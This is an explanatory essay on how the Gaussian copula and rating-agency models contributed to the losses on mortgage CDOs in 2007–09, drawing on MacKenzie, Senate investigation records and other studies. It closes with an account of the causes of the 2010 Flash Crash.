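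A higher correlation spreads losses more widely around the average, which is always *p*. A pool with a low correlation loses close to *p* almost every time, while one with a high correlation usually loses very little and occasionally loses a great deal.

### A worked example

Suppose the tranches below the AAA tranche make up 35% of the pool. The AAA tranche then loses money only if more than 35% of the loans default, so *x* is 35%, and Φ⁻¹(35%) is −0.385. With a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives

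Φ( (−1.645 + 0.837 × 0.385) / 0.548 ) = Φ(−2.41) ≈ 0.8%

| Default probability | Correlation | Chance that the AAA tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 22% |

Doubling the correlation harms the AAA tranche about as much as doubling the default probability. But the harm from a wrong correlation is limited. If the true default probability is 5%, no correlation can raise the tranche's chance of a loss above about 5.5%. A default probability of 20% raises that chance to 17% with the correlation unchanged.

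The formula can't determine whether the default probability is 5% or 20%. An analyst has to estimate it first, and will get a low figure if the data come from years when house prices rose. The AAA tranche will then look safe even if the formula and the correlation are both correct.

The agencies' own models were more elaborate than this. S&P's program for rating CDOs, CDO Evaluator, simulated defaults at random many thousands of times. This allowed each debt in the pool to have a different default probability, but the program still needed the same two inputs.

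### Where the default estimates came from

S&P rated the mortgage bonds themselves without a copula, by testing whether each tranche would survive a given level of defaults. An AAA tranche had to survive a repeat of the Great Depression. In MacKenzie's example, this might mean 10% of loans defaulting in a pool of ordinary mortgages and 40% in a pool of risky subprime ones. The agencies used statistical models, fitted to large databases of borrowers' payment histories, to predict how much worse a particular pool would perform than ordinary mortgages.

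Those histories contained only one recession since subprime lending had become a large business. It began around 2000, and the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments doubled in six months. Most investors in subprime bonds still lost nothing, because house prices were rising. Many borrowers in trouble could sell their homes, and lenders who foreclosed lost less. The bonds therefore looked safer than they were, since they had been through a recession but not a fall in house prices.

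The group that rated CDOs needed a default probability for each mortgage bond in the pool, but very few of these bonds had ever defaulted. S&P started with the default rates of companies with the same rating and scaled them down to fit the limited record of asset-backed securities, which had defaulted less often. MacKenzie compares the resulting estimates with what happened to subprime mortgage bonds issued from 2005 to 2007.

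| Rating | Chance of default within three years, as S&P assumed in June 2006 | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

A higher correlation alone probably would not have fixed the model. Under the one-factor formula, with S&P's default probability for BBB bonds and a correlation of 0.3, the chance that more than 56% of a large pool would default is about one in 2.7 million. Raising the correlation to 0.8 makes it about one in 660. The correlation matters far more here than in the earlier example because the default probability is so small. But one in 660 is still very unlikely, so, as with Goldman's 25 standard deviations, the sensible conclusion is that the default estimate was badly wrong too.

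Even with good data, the agencies had to estimate default risk very precisely. Coval and colleagues cite figures from Fitch, the third large rating agency, showing that the annual default rate of corporate bonds rises only from 0.02% in the safest of the ten investment grades to 0.75% in the riskiest. A small error in estimating defaults is therefore enough to put a bond in the wrong grade, and a CDO built from tranches magnifies such errors.

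### One rating in two steps

All three agencies split the rating of an ABS CDO between two groups. The ABS group had already rated the mortgage bonds. The CDO group took those ratings as given and treated the bonds much like corporate debt. This saved a great deal of work because the group could use its existing models with little or no change.

When S&P introduced CDO Evaluator in November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two companies in the same industry. Someone involved told MacKenzie that S&P chose this figure partly because it produced ratings similar to those from its previous method. S&P also used 0.3 for two asset-backed securities of the same type, such as two subprime mortgage bonds. The same person said staff had tried to estimate that correlation directly but had too little data.

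Moody's used a figure close to 0.3. Fitch seems to have used 0.55, but its model ran one year at a time, which may have cancelled out the extra caution. Fitch also had little influence by then because it rated only about 15% of CDOs in 2006–07.

In 2001 the correlation figure of 0.3 could seem cautious. An estimate from losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06. Subprime bonds then typically made up 30–40% of an ABS CDO's pool, and the rest might include securities backed by aircraft leases or credit-card debts. By 2004, subprime bonds commonly made up three-quarters or more.

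The rating agencies' deeper mistake was to treat a mortgage bond like a company. A company can fail for reasons of its own, such as fraud or a bad product, so pooling the debt of many companies spreads that risk. A mortgage bond already spreads the risk of individual defaults across thousands of loans from around the country. Its remaining risk comes mostly from events that affect all the loans, such as a national fall in house prices, and combining a hundred such bonds does little to reduce it. MacKenzie argues that the agencies were in effect counting the benefit of diversification twice.

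In the one-factor model, the share of defaults in a very large pool of mortgages depends only on the shared factor, *M*. If a hundred identical pools each have a BBB tranche, a low enough *M* wipes out all hundred tranches, and a higher *M* leaves them all intact. The tranches are almost perfectly correlated, even if the individual mortgages have a correlation of only 0.3, so pooling the tranches and dividing them again doesn't make any of the new securities safer.

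Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency calculated, out of curiosity, how often the BBB tranches of mortgage bonds would default together. They applied Vasicek's model to the mortgages, found that a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 fitted the bonds' ratings, and from that derived a correlation of about 0.8 between the tranches. They never wrote it up because ABS CDOs were not their responsibility and they considered their method simplistic. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that assuming a correlation of even 0.5 would have made mezzanine ABS CDOs unprofitable.

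### The buyers who used to check

Before ABS CDOs took over the market, some investors as well as the agencies checked mortgage bonds. Investors in the AAA tranches rarely looked at the loans, but those who bought the BBB tranches often did, because they would be among the first to lose money. They could ask for the electronic records of the individual mortgages and spend up to a week studying them. If they disliked what they found, they could refuse to buy until the bank changed the pool. The bank usually had to listen, since many deals were not viable without a buyer for those tranches.

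By 2006, ABS CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB tranches of subprime deals, and the time for checking them had often shrunk to less than a day. Some CDO managers still tried to avoid the worst lenders, but they earned their fees by completing deals, so they had to buy something. MacKenzie thinks this change plausibly encouraged reckless lending, though he calls the idea a hypothesis.

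Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that the securities that went into CDOs later suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of other asset-backed securities with the same initial rating. Even after controlling for the interest rate and other features that buyers could see, these securities did 50–100% worse. The people assembling CDOs evidently ended up with the weaker bonds within each grade. So even if the rating agencies had correctly estimated the default risk of the average BBB bond, that estimate would have been too low for a pool of these bonds.

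### Where the losses fell

| Firm | Losses on ABS CDOs |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | $34.1 billion |
| AIG | $33.2 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $26.1 billion |
| UBS | $21.9 billion |

These losses made up about 62% of Citigroup's total crisis losses and half of AIG's. In 2010, MacKenzie still considered the IMF's figure of $290 billion reasonable. In a later study, which Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite, Cordell and colleagues expected CDOs worth $641 billion to eventually lose $420 billion.

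CDOs were supposed to move these risks from the banks to many investors. But outside investors had little interest in the safest and largest tranche of an ABS CDO because it paid only about a quarter of a percentage point more than banks charged each other for loans. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept most of theirs. Other banks bought protection from AIG through credit default swaps, which left AIG with the losses.

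Credit default swaps also increased the total amount at stake. Banks could build a "synthetic" ABS CDO that insured mortgage bonds instead of buying them. Several CDOs could insure the same bond, and they all had to pay if it defaulted. The hedge funds and banks on the other side of these contracts made large profits.

A group of traders at Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion even though they correctly predicted that many subprime bonds would fail. They bought protection on $2 billion of BBB tranches, which would pay them if those tranches defaulted. To cover the cost, they sold protection on at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of ABS CDOs, whose pools consisted largely of the same kind of BBB bonds. This made sense only if some of those bonds would default and most of the others would not. MacKenzie writes that a trader in corporate CDOs would have seen this immediately, and that the bank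 would never have let that trader take such a large position.

### Downgrades and rating shopping

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008. Nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. The average cut was 4.7 steps on the rating scale in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. A five-step cut takes a bond from A to below investment grade. In 2002, a bad year for companies, Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 steps.

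They also looked for signs of rating shopping, in which the bank issuing a security picks the agency that will rate it most generously. Their sample was about 30,000 securities in the pools of 534 ABS CDOs. If banks had shopped around, securities rated by only one agency should have done worse.

After adjusting for differences in age and type, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely than others to have been downgraded by January 2008. Those rated only by S&P were the most likely of all. Among AAA securities the gap was about 14 points, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers set up the comparison differently. Without the adjustment, securities with one rating had a lower downgrade rate than those with three, at 13% and 22% respectively.

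This suggests that some shopping took place, but shopping can't explain most of the collapse, because only about 6% of the securities had a single rating and more than 80% had two or three. A second rating also added little, since S&P and Moody's gave exactly the same grade to 70% of the securities they both rated. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that competition may have pushed all the agencies towards lenient models, in which case a bank could benefit without choosing between them. They also think it likely that the models were simply wrong about how defaults would cluster.

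Ratings could also have become too generous without shopping. According to Faltin-Traeger and Mayer's summary, Griffin and Tang found that many CDOs received a larger share of AAA ratings than the agencies' published guidelines justified. For those CDOs, the agency's staff had added to any error in the model.

### What the formula contributed

S&P rated the mortgage bonds without the copula formula, so their performance helps separate the formula's effect from other problems in the ratings. S&P's method worked tolerably well for AAA subprime bonds, only 0.1% of which had defaulted by July 2009. Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, also judged those AAA ratings "not totally unreasonable", but found that the AAA ratings of mezzanine ABS CDOs could not be justified. More than half of the BBB bonds, which went into those CDOs, defaulted. The copula was used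 only after those bonds had been rated, when the CDO group used it to turn them into AAA securities.

Even at that step, the same formula produced very different results when people organized the work differently. Banks also built CDOs out of tranches of corporate CDOs, called CDO-squareds. Like ABS CDOs, these had two rounds of tranching, but the rating agencies' CDO groups were responsible for both. The groups put all the underlying companies into one pool and ran the copula on it, so they counted diversification only once and could see when the same company appeared in several of the CDOs. The resulting ratings left less profit for the banks, and the market for CDO-squareds stayed far smaller than the market for ABS CDOs.

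Ordinary corporate CDOs did not cause a similar disaster either, although the agencies rated them with the same family of models. This comparison is harder to interpret because, while CDOs weakened the terms of corporate loans too, the cheap credit also financed takeovers of larger companies, which tended to be safer borrowers.

David Li's version of the copula, the one in Salmon's article, had an even smaller role in the ratings. Li's advance was to model when each borrower would default, not just whether it would default within a fixed period. MacKenzie and Spears report that the agencies saw no urgent need for this. S&P adopted it only in December 2005, when the ABS CDO business was already very large, and Fitch never did.

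The copula made ABS CDOs easier to rate. To rate one properly, an agency would have had to combine the records of all the mortgages behind every bond, predict the defaults, and follow the losses up through both rounds of tranching. MacKenzie found no case of anyone doing this, and people in the business told him that computers still couldn't handle it in practice. With the copula, the CDO group needed only the bonds' existing ratings and a few assumptions about correlation and recoveries. In 2001, S&P's program could run 100,000 simulations on an ordinary PC in about two and a half minutes.

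## Did the people who used the mortgage models know they were flawed?

Many of the "quants" who built financial models for banks and hedge funds thought the Gaussian copula was seriously flawed, and several said so before the crisis. The best evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spears (2014), *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, which uses the same 114 interviews as their earlier article. Twenty-nine of the interviews were with quants, and eight of those took place before the credit markets broke down in the summer of 2007.

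The early interviews are better evidence than the later ones because the quants did not yet know how things would turn out. MacKenzie and Spears had not planned to ask for opinions of the copula, but five of the eight quants gave one anyway. The sample is small, and hedge funds' losses after General Motors' downgrade in May 2005 may already have turned these five against the model.

Four of the five disliked the copula. One was promoting a rival model and joked that the tape might run out before he finished listing the copula's faults. The other three had helped develop the copula models, so they had more reason to defend them. The fifth, a young quant at a hedge fund, praised the copula's flexibility and speed. But even he said it underestimated extreme events, and he was experimenting with a version that allowed for more of them. In *End-of-the-World Trade*, an essay he wrote as the crisis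 unfolded, MacKenzie recalled that even before the crisis he had not found one insider with complete confidence in the formula.

### What the modellers objected to

All five complained about what traders called the correlation skew. In the copula, the correlation describes the pool of debts behind a CDO, so it should be the same for every tranche. Quants could test this by putting the market price of a tranche into the model and solving for the correlation. The answer was always higher for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. Quants got round the problem by using different correlations for different tranches, which made the model match market prices but contradicted its basic assumption.

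Three of the five had a deeper objection. Quants value an option by looking for a set of trades in simpler assets that will produce the same payments. The option should cost the same as those trades, because otherwise anyone could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The copula did not provide such a set of trades. One quant agreed with people who called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", a way of filling in the gaps between known prices. Two others thought it matched the market only because everyone used it with much the same inputs.

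These quants mostly dealt with CDOs of corporate debt. MacKenzie and Spears report no objections from them that house prices might fall across the country or that the rating agencies had underestimated defaults on mortgage bonds. The interviews show that experts distrusted the formula, but not that they knew the mortgage ratings were wrong. One quant said the products behind the catastrophic losses were "less quanted or not quanted at all", meaning that quants like him had done little or no work on them.

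### Why they kept using it

Until about 2005, quants had no model they considered better for valuing CDOs. More attractive models then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small dealer in CDOs, that used one.

One reason was that traders at different firms needed a common way to describe a deal. If two traders agreed on a price for a complicated deal at five o'clock and the market moved overnight, the price would be out of date by morning. They could instead agree on a correlation of 12%, as in an example from a hedge fund manager, then put the morning's market data into their models and work out a new price. Both had to use the same kind of model. Even then, two firms' versions could turn the same correlation into slightly different prices, and traders gave up the practice for standardized products.

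Pay was a stronger reason. Most of these deals lasted five to ten years. Traders wanted the bank to count the whole expected profit on the day they made the deal, as "Day 1 P&L" (profit and loss), so that it would count toward that year's bonus. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year product for $100 million and uses its model to value it at $95 million, for an expected profit of $5 million. Suppose also that each year the trader works there, his bonus is 5% of the profit the bank counts that year.

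| Trader leaves after | Total bonus if the bank counts all the profit on the first day | Total bonus if the bank counts a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 years | $250,000 | $75,000 |
| 10 years | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Almost no trader stayed for ten years. The first-day bonus also depends entirely on the model's estimate. If the product is really worth $103 million, the bank has lost $3 million on the deal and paid a bonus for it. One interviewee said that in the early years of the market, traders often sold for 100 cents what their bank's system valued at about 70, and that a single trade could bring in $20 million in profit.

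Auditors became stricter about this after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Enron had counted first-day profits indiscriminately, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. The surviving auditors wanted the inputs to a valuation to be visible in the market. They also wanted the bank to have hedged the deal by making other trades that would offset its losses if prices moved.

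Auditors accepted a correlation as "observed" if traders had used the copula to calculate it from the prices of standardized CDO tranches, partly because everyone else used the same model. Banks' risk controllers used the copula to check hedges, so a trader who hedged with a different model, even a better one, would have seemed to them to be gambling. Each month, a service called Totem asked trading desks to price the same imaginary CDOs and sent back the other desks' answers anonymously, so a bank's accountants could see how close its prices were to everyone else's.

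Checks like these catch a trader who has strayed from the rest of the market, but not a mistake that the whole market shares.

A quant with a better model could also have lost money by using it. As long as other firms priced CDOs with the copula, hedges based on his model would not have matched movements in market prices, and he might have left the bank before anyone saw that he was right. One quant called this "the depressing thing" about his job. JPMorgan's quants had developed the standard version of the copula, but even that bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

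"Habit" is a slightly unfair word for what the quants did, because any of them who abandoned the copula alone would have been worse off. One said that a model's most important role at an investment bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L", and that without it the bank's traders "would leave and go to competitors".

### Choosing the riskiest bonds that would pass

Some firms in the mortgage CDO market had no model of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare. Anyone could download the program that S&P used to rate CDOs, so the people assembling them could check in advance what ratings a pool would get.

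Banks could also use the rating program to search for the most profitable pool. Suppose a bank can choose between two sets of BBB mortgage bonds, one paying 2 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate and the other 3. The higher rate suggests that investors consider the second set riskier. If the program treats all BBB mortgage bonds alike, the AAA tranche will be the same size either way. On a $500 million pool, the bank gains $5 million a year by choosing the riskier bonds.

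Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-paying pools that would still support a large enough AAA tranche. A third worked for a firm that had developed software for this and sold it to investment banks. MacKenzie and Spears blame the crisis on resourceful, well-informed people like these, who exploited the models, rather than on people who believed them too readily.

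The exploitation also made the models less accurate. MacKenzie and Spears call this counterperformativity, which means that using a model changes the world in a way that makes the model wrong. The agencies had used records from a period when CDOs bought few mortgage bonds to estimate how often the bonds would default. Because the estimates were low, CDOs of these bonds were very profitable and displaced the investors who used to check the loans. This probably made it easier for lenders to sell bad loans. Many of the new loans then defaulted together, so the ratings would have helped to make the estimates wrong even if they had been accurate at first.

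Using a model can also make its assumptions false, even when no one is manipulating it. Portfolio insurance relied on a theory in which prices move smoothly, but in 1987 the selling it required helped cause violent price swings.

MacKenzie and Spears conclude that it would be unreasonable to blame the copula in itself, because it had effects only in combination with the organizations that used it. Quants at investment banks used it to value CDOs of corporate debt, where a bad loss was about a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. Rating agencies used the same family of models, which helped produce the mortgage CDOs on which several firms each lost more than $20 billion.

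They also warn against reading their findings as simply a matter of greed. Even a completely selfish banker has to use the models and routines of his trade to work out what is in his interest, and he can't check which are right without relying on some of them.

### What people at the rating agencies wrote

The rating agencies' managers had the authority to change the models that everyone else relied on. For its report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained hundreds of thousands of documents from Moody's and S&P, including emails in which employees described faults in the models well before the crisis.

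Some of the faults were in the data. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while lenders were selling new and riskier kinds of mortgage. S&P did buy data, but its analysis of about 640,000 loans in 2002 implied that adjustable-rate loans were safer than fixed-rate ones. Staff found this implausible and left it out. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said that analysts had developed better methods by the time he left, but that managers didn't want to pay for the work needed to use them. S&P often had 92% of the market or more, and a better model would not have increased its revenue.

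S&P staff also delayed changes to their mortgage model to avoid losing customers. In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that a new version could have come out months earlier "if we didn't have to massage" the numbers for riskier loans "to preserve market share". According to a note on this exchange in the exhibits to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), S&P's staff had "known for some time" that the lowest-rated subprime tranches needed more protection against losses. This comes close to an admission that S&P was knowingly rating some bonds too high, although it does not concern the AAA tranches.

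The pressure came from bankers as well as managers. In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that a stricter model would kill its business rating mortgage securities. Richard Michalek, an analyst at Moody's, testified that after banks complained that he made too many comments on their documents, his department head asked him to explain why he should not be fired.

The evidence on correlation is less damning. Speaking with hindsight, Richard Gugliada, a former head of S&P's CDO group, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that S&P had set the correlation between mortgage bonds at 40 out of 100, when the crisis showed that 80 or 90 would have been closer. Gary Witt, a manager in Moody's CDO group, had worried about correlation at the time. In 2004 and 2005 he worked on a better method on nights and weekends, because deals filled the working week, and Moody's adopted part of it. Witt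 said he had not thought the ratings were wrong, only that Moody's was not "allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right".

Staffing figures support his account. In 1999 Moody's CDO group had seven lawyers and rated 40 to 60 deals a year. In 2006 it had about twelve and rated over 600, so the number of deals per lawyer had risen from fewer than nine to about fifty. Another 26 people monitored more than 13,000 CDO securities that Moody's had already rated. Moody's planned to publish that figure in an article, but someone who read a draft suggested leaving it out in case critics used it. Moody's and S&P were making record profits in these years.

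### The old ratings that nobody rechecked

The most serious evidence is that S&P and Moody's did not run subprime bonds they had already rated through their new, stricter models. In July 2006 S&P began to require 40% more protection for the investment-grade tranches of new subprime deals. An AAA tranche that had needed 20% of the pool beneath it to absorb losses, for example, would now need 28%. Moody's made a similar increase of about 30%.

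The agencies told the Senate investigators that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide to an existing bond's risk than a statistical model. The principle is reasonable, but many of the loans were less than a year old and had hardly any payment history. In October 2005 one S&P manager gave other reasons: a shortage of people and suitable models, and the disruption that mass rating changes could cause. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed to the investigators that staffing and disruption were the real reasons.

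S&P's CDO group had the same problem with a new version of its rating program, which seemed ready in the summer of 2005. The group took more than a year to start using it, partly because it could not decide what to do about old ratings. The group's head wrote that S&P lacked the capacity to rerun every deal, and that some colleagues doubted that doing so would be "the responsible thing to do to the market".

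The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that by 2006 both agencies "knew their ratings of RMBS and CDOs were inaccurate" (RMBS are residential mortgage-backed securities). This slightly overstates the evidence. The agencies knew they would now demand more protection for a similar new bond, and they chose not to find out how many old ratings would fall. At S&P, at least, that choice was deliberate and is hard to excuse as an honest mistake.

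### The agencies' defence

Moody's chief executive and the head of its derivatives group answered these charges in a joint statement, *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* (McDaniel and Yoshizawa, 2010). They said Moody's had published warnings about looser lending since 2003 and had steadily demanded more protection for subprime bonds. For the top tranche of a typical 2006 bond to lose a dollar, they said, more than half the mortgages behind it would have had to default, with lenders recovering only half the homes' appraised value. They said Moody's, like most other market participants and regulators, had not foreseen how fast or how far the housing market would fall. They added that ratings are opinions about the future, and that committees, not individual analysts, decide them.

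The calculation is a fair defence of the top ratings on mortgage bonds, few of which had defaulted by mid-2009. It does not justify the ratings of the CDOs that people built out of the BBB tranches, which had far less protection. The warnings since 2003 both help and hurt Moody's defence, because they show that it knew lending standards were falling and can only argue that it underestimated the consequences.

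McDaniel and Yoshizawa also said that Moody's had not anticipated the extent of fraud in mortgage applications. The FBI had been warning publicly about mortgage fraud since 2004, but neither Moody's nor S&P made sure that anyone had checked the loan data they received. Raiter told the Senate investigators that S&P discouraged its staff from even using the term "due diligence", because it might expose the company to liability. In 2007, Fitch examined the files of 45 subprime loans and found apparent fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one. Fitch had picked loans that looked suspicious, so the result does not show how common fraud was, but it does show that some could be found with little work.

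### Who had reason not to ask

Blumenthal (2010), who was suing Moody's and S&P as Connecticut's attorney general, accused them in *Testimony of Attorney General Richard Blumenthal* of having "knowingly failed to fulfill their representations" that they were independent. Coburn (2010), in *Statement of Senator Tom Coburn*, wrote that they had proved "not up to the task" of forecasting. Both can be right, because an agency can mislead people about its independence and still believe its forecasts.

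The emails support Blumenthal's charge fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence that the agencies knew their AAA ratings on CDOs would collapse. In December 2006 an S&P analyst did hope that colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters", but this was a joke that showed unease rather than a forecast. The next month an S&P manager preparing a presentation asked colleagues for a crash course on the hidden risks in CDOs of mortgage bonds. In August 2007 someone at Moody's passed on a forecast that 10% of the senior AAA tranches in one sample of these CDOs would default, and called it "depressing". These people do not sound as if they had known all along that the ratings would collapse.

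The banks that assembled CDOs are harder to judge. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) points out that some of these banks also owned mortgage lenders, so they should have known more about the loans than anyone. Yet they lost heavily on AAA tranches of their own CDOs. Bankers who deliberately picked risky bonds probably either thought the AAA tranche was safe anyway or did not expect to bear the losses themselves.

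Banks could have found out more about the risk of these CDOs. Goldman Sachs was a partial exception, since it estimated that risk from market prices instead of the history of mortgage defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest this may help explain why Goldman began to leave the subprime market in late 2006. They could not test the idea because Goldman was facing lawsuits and its staff would not have been free to talk.

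Investors could also have done their own analysis with Intex, a program that calculated what each tranche would pay if a given share of mortgages defaulted. But after interviewing 90 people in these markets, Hardie and MacKenzie concluded that the returns on a mortgage CDO were too low to pay for a proper analysis of it. Deutsche Bank earned about 0.1% a year on its commitments to support investments of this kind. At that rate, a $50 million holding brings in $50,000 a year, which would not cover the salary of one skilled analyst. The managers whom investors paid to choose a CDO's bonds also earned low fees, and did little analysis in return.

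An investor in that position could pay for the analysis and lose money, or trust the rating and spend little. An investor who couldn't afford the analysis could also refuse to buy the product.

The SEC had even less opportunity to check the models. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) puts the SEC's lack of oversight first among the reasons the agencies misjudged the new mortgages. Congress passed a law in 2006 to strengthen that oversight, but the same law barred the SEC from regulating the methods used in rating models. Even if SEC staff had discovered that S&P's correlation was half what it should have been, they could not have made S&P change it.

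## What caused the Flash Crash of 2010?

Investigators have reconstructed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 almost order by order, but they have blamed different causes over time. Officials first looked for a typing error, then focused on a mutual fund company's sale of futures, and five years after the crash charged a man who traded alone in London. Economists have also studied the role of high-frequency traders and of links between markets.

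### The sequence on 6 May

Bad news about European debt had been pushing share prices down since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started selling 75,000 E-minis to protect its funds against further losses. An E-mini is a small, electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500. The order was worth about $4.1 billion.

An execution algorithm placed the orders. It was programmed to target sales equal to 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", in the words of a September 2010 report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

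High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought some of the first contracts. The arbitrageurs spread the selling to the stock market, as they had in 1987. High-frequency traders rarely hold much for long, and they soon began selling the same contracts to one another again and again, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato.

The times below come from the September report, from the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and from the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), filed in a later lawsuit.

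| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-minis fall 3% |
| 2:45 | E-minis fall another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| About 2:51 | Waddell & Reed's program finishes |
| 3:08 | E-minis are nearly back to their price before the plunge |

When the pause in E-mini trading began, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's computers halt trading when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders. The same safeguard had halted the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008.

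Some individual shares crashed while the E-mini was recovering. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 and at one cent at 2:49. Market makers in shares had to quote a price at all times, and some did so with "stub quotes", absurd prices at which they never expected to trade. Once the real buyers had left, sell orders reached those quotes. Many of these orders came from ordinary investors, whose stop-loss orders had turned into instructions to sell at any price. The rules that allowed stub quotes therefore matter more in explaining Accenture's fall to a cent than whatever caused the E-mini's 5% fall.

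### Why a volume-linked rule speeds up

Selling a fixed share of the volume makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. Over the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-minis traded each minute. At that pace, Waddell & Reed's program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Instead, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after the pause, or more than 7,000 a minute. It sold fastest while prices were recovering because volume was so high by then.

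The program could also react to trading that its own sales had set off. If it sold a contract and high-frequency traders then resold that contract several times within a minute, the program counted all of those trades as volume.

| Minute | Program's sales if each contract trades once | If each trades 6 times | If each trades 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 2,115 |
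| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 8,959 |

At 9%, the program's sales level off as long as each contract trades no more than 11 times. If contracts trade more often than that, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

The last column does not describe what happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of E-mini trading on the three previous days and 29% on the day of the crash, so their trades with one another can't explain most of the day's extra volume. But the program would have sped up in response to anyone's trading, including that of other investors rushing to sell.

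### From a typing error to one big sale

In the first official review, by 18 May, the staffs of the CFTC and SEC had found no evidence of the typing error that the press reported on the day of the crash, or of hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. They listed several other possible causes. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges carried on, which may have sent sell orders to places with fewer buyers. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to a third because it was slow to respond. The staffs had already noticed the large seller, which they did not name, and pointed out that it and others had made hedges of similar size before.

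In September they centred their account on the sale. They wrote that the seller "chose" to use an automated algorithm and that the sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*, an order like this would typically take several hours, but this one took 20 minutes. So the program did what someone had set it to do, and a slower setting was available.

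People interpreted the same report differently. The Economist's headline included the words "one big bad trade", but CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", because markets had been nervous all day and buyers were already scarce when the sale began.

Waddell & Reed told reporters in May that its trades were part of the "normal operation of our flexible portfolio funds" (Fortune, 2010). The company that owns the Chicago exchange similarly wrote in an internal document, obtained by Reuters, that the sale only "superficially appeared to be anomalous activity", according to Little Green Footballs' repost of the Reuters story, *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge*. The sale was less than 2% of the E-minis traded that day.

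That last figure understates how large the order was, because most of the day's volume came from traders who bought and sold the same contracts within minutes or seconds, while Waddell & Reed only sold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the order was almost 19 times that size. Size alone doesn't explain the fall, though. Kyle and Obizhaeva's model predicted that a sale this large would lower prices by only about 0.6%, but they fell by about 5%.

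The data company Nanex objected that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which puts less pressure on prices than selling immediately. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that about half of its orders were to sell immediately.

Some in the industry thought nobody had done anything very wrong. In his trade-press column *The Telltale Trade*, Daly called Waddell & Reed's sale an inopportune trade that "could have happened to anyone", though he also questioned whether it was wise to use a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for so large an order. His first remark excuses the firm only if other firms routinely sold this much, this fast, without a price limit.

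### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used the trading records of more than 15,000 accounts to study whether the professionals who usually buy from sellers and sell to buyers behaved differently during the crash. They classified accounts by their trading in the three days before the crash, so that what an account did that afternoon would not affect its category. Among accounts that traded a lot but held little, they called the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

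The High Frequency Traders' habits did not change during the crash. On ordinary days they tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell, and the link between their purchases and price movements stayed the same in the crash. Although the Market Makers' behaviour did change, they held on to their contracts until after the pause in trading. The High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before it, as prices were dropping sharply.

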